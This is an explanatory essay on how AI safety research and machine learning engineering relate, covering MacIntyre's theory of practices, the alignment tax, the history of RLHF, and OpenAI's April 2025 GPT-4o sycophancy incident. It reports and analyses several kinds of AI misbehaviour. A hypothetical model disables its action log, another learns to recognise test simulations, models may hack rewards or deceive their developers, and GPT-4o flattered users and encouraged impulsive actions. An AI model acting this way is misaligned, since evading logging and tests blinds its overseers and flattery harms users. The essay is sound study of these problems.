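# How AI safety research and machine learning engineering relate as practices

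## Two practices and four ways they could relate

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend), testing models for dangerous abilities, designing safeguards, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Machine learning engineering is a much larger field. Safety researchers are most concerned with one part of it, capability engineering, which is the research and engineering that makes models more able, faster or cheaper. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. These companies also employ many of the people who study how such models could do harm. The two groups share code, colleagues and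 compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models), and some people belong to both.

People disagree about how AI safety research and machine learning engineering should relate. One view is that safety work exists to make products reliable. A second is that it sets conditions engineers must meet before they proceed. A third is that the two should be kept separate, and a fourth is that each advances fastest alongside the other. A company that adopts one of these views also decides, knowingly or not, which work comes first, who gets staff and compute, and how to judge whether a safety team has done its job well.

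### What the two groups do in a working week

To build a frontier model, engineers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. They then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, in which they reward some of its outputs or actions over others. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and faults can occur at any hour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advertises for a training engineer who can think clearly while debugging "complex, time-sensitive issues" and handling several urgent problems at once. One typical project in the advertisement is scaling up the training of reward models to versions with many more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Reward models score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

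Good work in machine learning engineering is usually measured by a number. Improvement on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, drives most machine learning papers, according to *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site that urges the two groups to work together. The post lists several reasons researchers enjoy capability work, including the satisfaction of watching the loss curve go down, which means that the model's error is shrinking during training. Engineers also earn their colleagues' respect by reaching the same score with half the compute or finding the fault that made a run unstable.

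A safety researcher's week looks similar at first glance. Anthropic's advertisement for alignment researchers lists building tools to measure the effectiveness of new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules), writing scripts that generate test questions, and running experiments that feed into the company's safety policy. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), surveys the field more widely. Some researchers do red-teaming, which means writing down what an ill-intentioned user wants, knows and can do, then attacking the model as that user. Others work on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. To test a supervision method, they pick a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good behaviour out of the model, and the expert grades the result.

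The two practices differ more in what counts as success than in their tasks. A safety researcher succeeds by showing how a system fails, or by giving good reason to believe that it will not fail in a particular way. The second kind of result is hard to judge. If a red team finds no failures in a week, the model may be safe or the red team may be weak, and a good researcher has to find out which.

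The skills overlap heavily. Anthropic asks its alignment researchers for "significant" software, machine learning or research engineering experience, but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research. Another Anthropic advertisement combines both kinds of work in one job. The engineer builds infrastructure for testing new grading rubrics on small models, and also develops automated systems that detect reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the intended task. Advertisements describe the employee a company hopes to find, and these all come from one company that has built its reputation on safety. Still, they suggest that it would be hard to divide the staff into safety researchers and engineers by watching them work.

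### Practices, institutions and support practices

If the daily tasks are so alike, the two groups must differ in what they are trying to be good at. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offered terms for describing this difference in *After Virtue* (1981). He defined a practice as a complex cooperative activity that a society has established and that has its own standards of excellence, which partly define the activity. People who try to meet those standards gain goods that belong to the activity itself, and they extend both their own abilities and the shared idea of what the activity is for.

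His best-known example is a child learning chess, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains at length. An adult offers the child candy for playing and more for winning. The candy gives the child a reason to win, and therefore a reason to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time the child may come to enjoy the particular skill of chess, and from then on cheating defeats the purpose. Skill at chess is an internal good, because nobody can get it except by playing chess. Candy, money, power and fame are external goods. People can get them in many ways, and the more one person has, the less remains for others. By contrast, a finely played game benefits the loser too, and other players can study it.

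MacIntyre defined the boundary of a practice loosely. He counted chess and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe or planting turnips. By that measure, writing a script to generate test questions and restarting a crashed training run are not practices, but the larger activities they belong to may be.

Practices need institutions to fund them. ProPEL Matters' *MacIntyre on practices and education* (2015) quotes a passage from *After Virtue* in which MacIntyre distinguishes practices, such as physics and medicine, from institutions, such as laboratories and hospitals. Institutions acquire money and distribute money, power and status as rewards, which leaves the practice "always vulnerable to the acquisitiveness of the institution". He thought practitioners could resist this only through virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness.

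An AI company is an institution in this sense, and it houses both practices. It supplies salaries. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year in March 2026. It also supplies compute, which behaves like an external good because an hour of chip time used for testing can't be used for training. Knowledge is less exclusive. If a safety researcher works out why a model cheats on programming tasks, the training engineer can use the explanation too. Much of the rivalry between the two groups is therefore over compute, staff and standing, while much of what they give each other is knowledge. The candy problem also applies. If a company pays a bonus for every safety test its model passes, a team could put the test questions into the training data and collect the bonus without anyone learning whether the model is safe.

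Peli Grietzer took up MacIntyre's idea in *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient. Grietzer describes a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and criteria for judging actions, in which actions that score well reliably lead to more actions that score well. The main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has remarked that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, and Grietzer thinks this tendency is part of what makes "good mathematics" a usable idea.

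Every practice depends on other work to keep it going, such as building offices for mathematicians, coaching athletes or raising money. Grietzer calls such work a support practice and holds that each kind has its own "role-morality" towards the practice it supports. A good couples' therapist, for example, serves the couple's relationship without being part of it, and has different standards from the couple's.

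Grietzer's essay is about AI agents, including whether an AI devoted to mathematics would stay within mathematics or seize the Earth's resources for more computing power. It does not cover how safety research relates to engineering, so applying the notion to those fields extends it. The extension is useful because it distinguishes serving a practice from obeying it. If safety research supports engineering as a therapist supports a couple, engineers may choose the project but may not dictate what safety researchers conclude. The relation can also run the other way, since capability engineers build the models and tools without which safety researchers would have little to study.

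The idea of a support practice only partly fits safety research. As Grietzer points out, a support practice looks after the practice it supports, and nothing in that role protects anyone else. An AI therapist might take excellent care of a marriage on Mars while stripping the Earth of resources for compute. Grietzer's remedy is to add virtues that apply to every activity, such as honesty and kindness. Safety research, however, is supposed to protect outsiders as part of its own job, including people who will never buy the product.

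### Whether safety research is a field of its own

The discussion so far has assumed that safety research has its own standards. Some people doubt this, and others accept it but disagree about what distinguishes the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the simplest criterion: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this criterion, work on bias, misinformation or loss of privacy counts as AI safety just as work on catastrophe does. Work on AI and legitimate power, or on how AI could help people flourish, mostly doesn't count, because its purpose is not to reduce harm.

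They argue against two narrower definitions. One limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The other, more relevant to the relation with engineering, makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely each is, and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. They grant that the two fields are similar. Researchers who study how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, or who detect anomalies, estimate a component's reliability much as an aircraft engineer might, and studying badly specified rewards is a form of hazard identification.

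They object that if the definition means only that both fields aim to reduce harm, it adds nothing to the simple criterion. To add something, it must mean that work counts as AI safety in so far as it uses safety engineering's methods. That would exclude the theoretical question of whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the compute used in training. They add that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. A company could adopt the engineering definition, profess a commitment to safety, and ignore all of this work.

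Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions by two purposes: a good one should explain what unites the field's recognised research, and it should help to reduce harm. Their case is strong on the first purpose, but on the second, the comparison they set up nearly guarantees their conclusion. They argue that a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction would reduce harm more than communities that add some further restriction. This is true if the community can estimate expected harm reduction well, but such estimates are difficult, which is one reason people adopt restrictions. Their practical advice is that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This advice is about combining work on different harms, and it leaves open whether safety researchers and capability engineers should sit together.

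Defining safety research by its aims has another weakness inside a company, where almost anyone can claim the right aim. An engineer may sincerely believe that building the world's most capable model will reduce harm, because a careful company will then have it.

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, prefers to look at how the research proceeds. He thinks "aligned" and "capable" are good descriptions of AI systems but poor descriptions of research. He thinks research can't be sorted by its effects because important discoveries have many effects at once. For example, training on human feedback made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks, and interpretability lets researchers inspect a model and also extract more capable behaviour from it. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely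 hard may regard most existing alignment research as useless or harmful. Much machine learning research also improves performance on narrow tasks and counts as neither alignment nor general capability work.

Ngo instead proposes two marks of alignment research. The first is attention to the worst case. Most machine learning researchers try to raise a model's average performance, while alignment researchers try to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. For example, a model that behaved well in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 would have an excellent average, but if it held ten million conversations a day, it would behave badly in a thousand of them. The second mark is a scientific interest in how the model reasons internally, and not only in what it does. Ngo combines the two marks in a grid. Scaling, which means making models bigger, sits in the corner for average-case engineering,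 and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, sits in the opposite corner. Training on human feedback falls in between, so the grid forms a spectrum with no clear border.

Ngo uses computer security to explain why worst-case work needs its own people. Ideally, every programmer would write secure code, and security would hardly exist as a separate speciality. In practice, building secure systems takes different skills, and it rarely happens unless security is some team's main priority, because everyone else is under pressure to make the product work for ordinary users. He expects the same pressure in AI.

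Some of Ngo's readers would rather define alignment research by the researcher's goal. They argue that people usually state their motives openly, while a place on Ngo's grid is open to argument, and that someone who cares about the outcome is more likely to pick useful problems. Ngo replies that science normally judges the work, not the worker. Under his readers' definition, someone could read everything published by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, and still not know whether Olah is an alignment researcher. Ngo also fears that grants would go to applicants who profess the right beliefs. A stronger criticism of his scheme is that, although its two marks identify a distinct kind of skill, work with both marks can still advance capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, kept some of its work on agent foundations secret for that reason.

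### Four views and two measures of cost and gain

There are roughly four positions in this dispute, although few people hold any of them in pure form. The names below are not established terms.

On the service view, safety work exists to make engineers' products reliable, so engineers set its priorities. On the veto view, safety researchers set conditions that engineers must meet before continuing. On the separation view, the two are distinct practices, and each needs its own staff, budget and standards. On the mutual-support view, each practice supplies the other with methods, systems or problems, so they advance best together.

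| View | Order of work | Staff and compute | Test of good safety work | When goals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | The product plan decides what safety staff examine, and when | A share of the product budget | The product fails less often and ships on time | Engineering leaders decide after hearing the safety staff |
| Veto | The next stage waits until the model meets a condition fixed in advance | Enough to reach a verdict before the deadline | The condition catches real dangers and seldom raises false alarms | Work stops until the model meets the condition |
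| Separation | Each group follows its own agenda | A protected budget that engineering cannot draw on | Other safety researchers find the work sound | Somebody above both groups decides |
| Mutual support | Both groups choose problems whose solution helps both | A common pool, with people moving between teams | Models become safer and more useful | The groups look for a method that serves both goals |

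The alignment tax is useful for comparing the views. It is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. If the best model a company can build on a given budget scores 80 on a usefulness scale, and the best one that also meets a safety requirement scores 77, the tax is three points. The tax can be negative when a safety method also improves the product, as training on human feedback did. A company will adopt such a method even if it doesn't care about safety.

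Differential progress is safety progress beyond what a general rise in capability would have brought. Suppose a new model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and its predecessor refused 80%. If the new model would have refused 87% with no new safety work, because it understands requests better, then seven of the ten percentage points came from capability and three are differential progress. Differential progress is hard to measure because the 87% is a guess about a model that was never built.

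Safety work with a low or negative tax fits easily into the service view, but the rest tends to be postponed. A veto is meant to make a company accept a tax it would otherwise avoid. Separation makes most sense if some differential progress comes only from work that engineers have no reason of their own to do, which is Ngo's point about security.

The mutual-support view rests on the hope that the tax is often negative, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives reasons for that hope. Alignment poses basic machine learning problems, such as how to learn from sparse human preferences or how to remove knowledge from a trained model, and solving them can allow a product to launch. Safety researchers also need to follow the newest systems. A model that accepts longer documents, for example, gives attackers new places to hide instructions. The post relies mainly on a long list of projects that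 could serve both groups, but such a list cannot show how often the groups' goals conflict. The post also doesn't consider differential progress. A project that raises safety and capability equally may leave the world no safer if people then trust the stronger model with more dangerous work.

### One ambiguous warning under each view

A hypothetical case shows where the views differ. A company is halfway through training a model, and the run is on schedule. The next stage is reinforcement learning on long tasks that the model will do by itself. First, safety researchers place a saved copy of the model in 200 simulated office jobs and count how often it switches off the log that records its actions. It does so in three jobs, or 1.5%, and the company's limit is 1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3% and 4.3% (a 95% confidence interval), so the researchers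 can't tell whether the model exceeds the limit. With three more weeks, they could run and read 6,000 jobs. A true rate of 1.5% would then produce a measured rate of roughly 1.2% to 1.8%, and a true rate of 0.5% would produce roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. The larger test would therefore show whether the model exceeds the limit, unless its true rate is almost exactly 1%.

A manager who holds the service view asks how the behaviour would affect customers. Nobody outside the company will use the model for months, so the manager lets the run continue, has the extra testing done alongside it as staffing allows, and adds any confirmed fault to the list of repairs due before release. This is sensible if harm can begin only at release. But in the next stage the model will act by itself for long stretches, and a model that switches off its log could do damage then, or learn to hide the habit, before the testing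 is finished.

Under the veto view, the outcome depends on how someone worded the condition months earlier. If training may proceed only once researchers have shown that the rate is below 1%, the run stops, because they have not shown it. If training must stop once they have shown that the rate is above 1%, the run continues, because they have not shown that either. The two rules differ only in who bears the burden of proof. Under the stricter rule, the company loses three weeks and may later learn that the true rate was 0.5%. Engineers who have been through a few such false alarms will press for a looser rule, and MacIntyre's remark about truthfulness applies in practice here, because researchers who foresee that pressure may be tempted to shade their next report in either direction.

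Where the company has adopted separation, the safety team starts on the 6,000 jobs that afternoon, with compute that nobody can take from it, and reports its findings by the standards of its own field. However good the report is, a protected budget does not stop a training run, and separation alone does not determine whether the run should wait. Someone above both groups has to weigh an uncertain danger against a delay whose cost the finance department can calculate to the dollar. That is why people who favour separate teams often want a veto as well. A company can have both, or it can fund a good safety team and then overrule it.

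Colleagues who believe in mutual support would begin by reading the three bad transcripts together. Perhaps they find that the reward model gave extra credit for speed, and that keeping the log made the model slower. The engineers correct the reward, which also stops the model from taking other shortcuts, and the run resumes within days and produces a better model. This is the best of the outcomes, but it depends on there being a shared cause. If the transcripts explain nothing, colleagues who hold this view have no rule for deciding what to do with the run, and whoever has authority decides. Even after a successful repair, a model that no longer switches off its log in these simulations may have lost the tendency, or may have learned to recognise the simulations. The researchers would need new tests and most of their three weeks to tell which.

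## How a safety method, training on human feedback, became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form in 2017, partly because they worried about AI systems that pursue badly specified goals. By the end of 2022, OpenAI was using it to train ChatGPT. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls RLHF the most prominent example of alignment work that also improved capabilities, and both supporters and critics of the mutual-support view cite this example.

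### How people's comparisons become a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a formula that rewards the model for doing well. This is easy for a video game, which already keeps score. It is much harder for a robot cleaning a table, because a formula based on the robot's sensors can only approximate what people mean by a clean table. The robot may find a way to score well and leave the table dirty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to the wider concern that AI systems' objectives may differ from human values. They proposed learning the reward from people's judgements, because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one or write an equation for one.

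The method runs three processes at once. A simulated robot or game player acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward predicted by a separate network, the reward model. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far. Because people keep judging new behaviour, they can correct the reward model's mistakes when the robot or player starts to exploit them.

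The reward model gives each clip a score. With a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips, but the mathematics is the same. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 9.04, or 82%. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the error is 0.20 and the scores change little. If the person picks B, the error is 1.70, and training lowers A's score and raises B's by more. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Chess ratings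 work the same way, with a gap of 1.5 here equal to about 260 Elo points.

To correct for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 82% in this example to about 79%. Contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They usually needed three to five seconds per comparison, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no reward formula. On some standard tasks, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress.

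### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. His first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first language project in 2019, and a follow-up project polished the result until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, an effort that eventually became a separate team.

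The result was InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. The researchers started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next fragment of internet text. GPT-3 could do many tasks, but it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When the researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments.

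Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. This was a quick way to collect comparisons, because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. Third, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the model from the first step to give answers that scored well on the reward model. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, so the training followed what customers wanted to do.

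The main finding was that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. That rate fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

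The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it had not learned more about the world than the large one. The prompts also suited it, because customers had written most of them for a model that follows instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. New contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that the model did not just please the original 40 contractors, although the comparison still measured usefulness to OpenAI's customers and not safety in general.

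InstructGPT also gave engineers a commercial reason to train models on human feedback. Training its largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation across the imitation and reinforcement learning steps, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. That is less than 2%, although it excludes experimental runs and the cost of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

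Safety improved less consistently. When the researchers asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. When they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following the request. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

Training on human feedback became a product method partly because the researchers put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful. In the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they described as "what we really care about". They left the design of a model that refuses harmful requests to later work. They thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause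 harm.

### How OpenAI reduced the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the model more useful to customers but worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They wanted to avoid it because companies may choose a more capable model over an aligned one.

Their solution was to change what the model was optimising. During reinforcement learning, the model was already trying to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the version that had learned to imitate the contractors. The researchers added a third term, which rewarded it for continuing to predict ordinary internet text:

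objective = reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) + γ × (log-probability of ordinary text)

The first two terms, the reward and the penalty, apply to the model's answer. β sets the strength of the penalty, and γ sets the strength of the third term. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 2.0, the model has become eight times as likely to give it, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21, which leaves 1.79. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The third term helps the model keep the skills it learned from internet text.

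This change reduced the losses on every test, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. It still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, raising β, but this substantially reduced the reward and never fully recovered the lost scores on the reading tests.

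InstructGPT was more useful to customers but slightly worse at translation, so its alignment tax was negative by the first measure and positive by the second. The gain in usefulness mattered more to OpenAI because open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of its customers' requests, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

### The dispute over whether RLHF made AI safer

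OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. People who worried about AI risk began to argue about whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF.

Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He had never expected RLHF to be enough, because people would struggle to judge the consequences of a capable model's actions, and a model might behave well only until it had a chance to do serious damage. He wanted to study more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge an answer. These methods also need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, so he thought researchers should get the simple version working first. By building it, they would also learn how to turn theory into practice and find out which of the predicted failures happen.

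Christiano's critics objected that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous capabilities closer. He thought this effect was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought that keeping AI less useful would lead people to underestimate it, which would make progress more abrupt once they realized what it could do. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

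One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT attracted attention mainly because anyone could easily talk to it. They disagreed less than it first appeared, because the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion was therefore an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that the whole release of ChatGPT, of which RLHF was only a part, had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

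In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. One critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a marketable chatbot. But the critic was an outsider guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought poor training data could explain the behaviour.

Much of the dispute depends on what would have happened without the safety researchers. If product teams would soon have developed RLHF themselves, the researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve little credit for making models better behaved. Christiano argued that an early start let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. However, he acknowledged that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting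 at roughly a hundredth of the model size they turned out to need. He conceded that researchers could have worked on methods that suited small models while waiting for others to develop RLHF. He considered this the most convincing argument that his work had mattered little.

Whether RLHF does more good than harm also depends on how AI systems fail. If failures worsen gradually, every improvement in safety prevents some harm. But if a system can appear safe for years and then fail catastrophically, RLHF may fix the small, visible faults that would otherwise discourage a company from deploying it. Christiano doubted that RLHF would hide problems like this, because researchers can still train models without it and study them.

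In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, is the power it would give to whoever used it. For example, it might help a small group design a pandemic virus, even if it never escaped human control. Alignment makes AI behave in ways that customers, governments and journalists accept, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Nielsen calls alignment work "market-supplied safety". Companies have much less reason to pay for preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, and he thinks society spends far too little on that.

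In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen used RLHF as his main example. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed. Its success drew money and talent into a race to build more powerful systems. He compared alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually swim worse. He also doubted that well-behaved products would protect people for long, since armies and criminals can adapt the same models. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that he could retrain a freely available model for a few hundred dollars to give much more help with pandemic agents.

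Nielsen's argument depends on the unproven claim that superintelligent AI would make some cheap and catastrophic technology widely available. If that claim is false, keeping AI under control matters more than he allows. But his practical advice doesn't depend entirely on it. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. If companies would have paid for RLHF anyway, as Christiano believed, researchers who want to add something new have a reason to work on problems that companies neglect. This supports the separation view, at least for how safety funders spend their money.

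### Interpretability and new model designs

Engineers have also used interpretability research to design more efficient models. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms that form inside transformers, the standard type of language model. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow again. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) explains that when these mechanisms form, a model's error drops noticeably and it gets much better at learning from examples in its prompt. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea to investigate why some alternatives to transformers were worse at language. They tested small models on an induction task and a related memory task, in which a model might read "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1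 a" and have to answer "2". Transformers scored 100% on the induction task, while two older alternatives scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The researchers then designed a component called H3, which scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on the memory task. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) matched the quality of a GPT model with 20% less computation, and *LOLAMEME* (2024) lists associative recall, the same kind of memory task, among the tests of their design. Engineers had used simple memory tests before anyone described induction heads, so it is hard to say how much of this progress came from interpretability. Its role in H3 is clearer, and H3 was meant to improve language modelling, not safety.

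### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

RLHF teaches a model to do what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a mild version of this problem. They had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

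OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

In its second account, OpenAI explained that it trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

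A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.55. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training makes the model more flattering even though the individual scores are the same. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

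Before the release, most of the evidence was favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

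OpenAI released the update despite the expert testers' impressions because users in the trial had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the new model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the training.

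The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules for launches. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and the company had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track overall progress. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and explain each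 update's known limitations. For some updates, it planned to let volunteers try the model first.

These rules moved OpenAI from the service view towards the veto view. Before April 2025, testers could raise concerns, but favourable user data could outweigh them. Under the new rules, a concern about behaviour can stop a release even without data to support it. Much depends on who decides whether a vague concern is serious enough, and neither account named that person or team. There will be pressure to discount such concerns again, because a company would release very little if it delayed every update that someone found slightly odd.

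### Human feedback in 2026

Developers still train models on human feedback in 2026, but they combine it with other signals. In May 2025, OpenAI described a typical mix. It first trained a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers for being correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers don't need people to compare two attempts. They still rely on human preferences for tone and tact, which are harder to check automatically. They also have AI models grade answers against written principles, which costs less than hiring people. Some use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on people's comparisons.

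## Anthropic's argument for doing safety research at a frontier company

The researchers who turned human feedback into a method for building products worked at OpenAI, where they could train some of the largest models in the world. In 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough about safety, but they still wanted to work on large models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research has to use frontier models, so a company that puts safety first has to build them.

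### The argument, premise by premise

The essay starts by arguing that scientists learn faster when they can test their ideas on the thing they are studying. In AI safety, that means training models and running experiments on them. People who only theorise can easily worry about the wrong problem. For a long time, many AI researchers feared that neural networks would get stuck in local minima, parameter settings that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Few of them foresaw adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a network fail, which turned out to be widespread.

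Anthropic grants that this does not yet show a need for large models, since researchers could experiment on small ones. It needs several further premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Some of the most serious dangers may arise only in models near human level. A model might have to understand its own situation before it could deceive its developers, for example.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers by a set of written principles.
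3. Dangers and safety methods both change as models grow. Researchers care most about future models, so they have to follow these changes as far up as they can.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.
5. Paying to send questions to another company's model is not enough. Researchers who study a model's internals or retrain it need the model itself.

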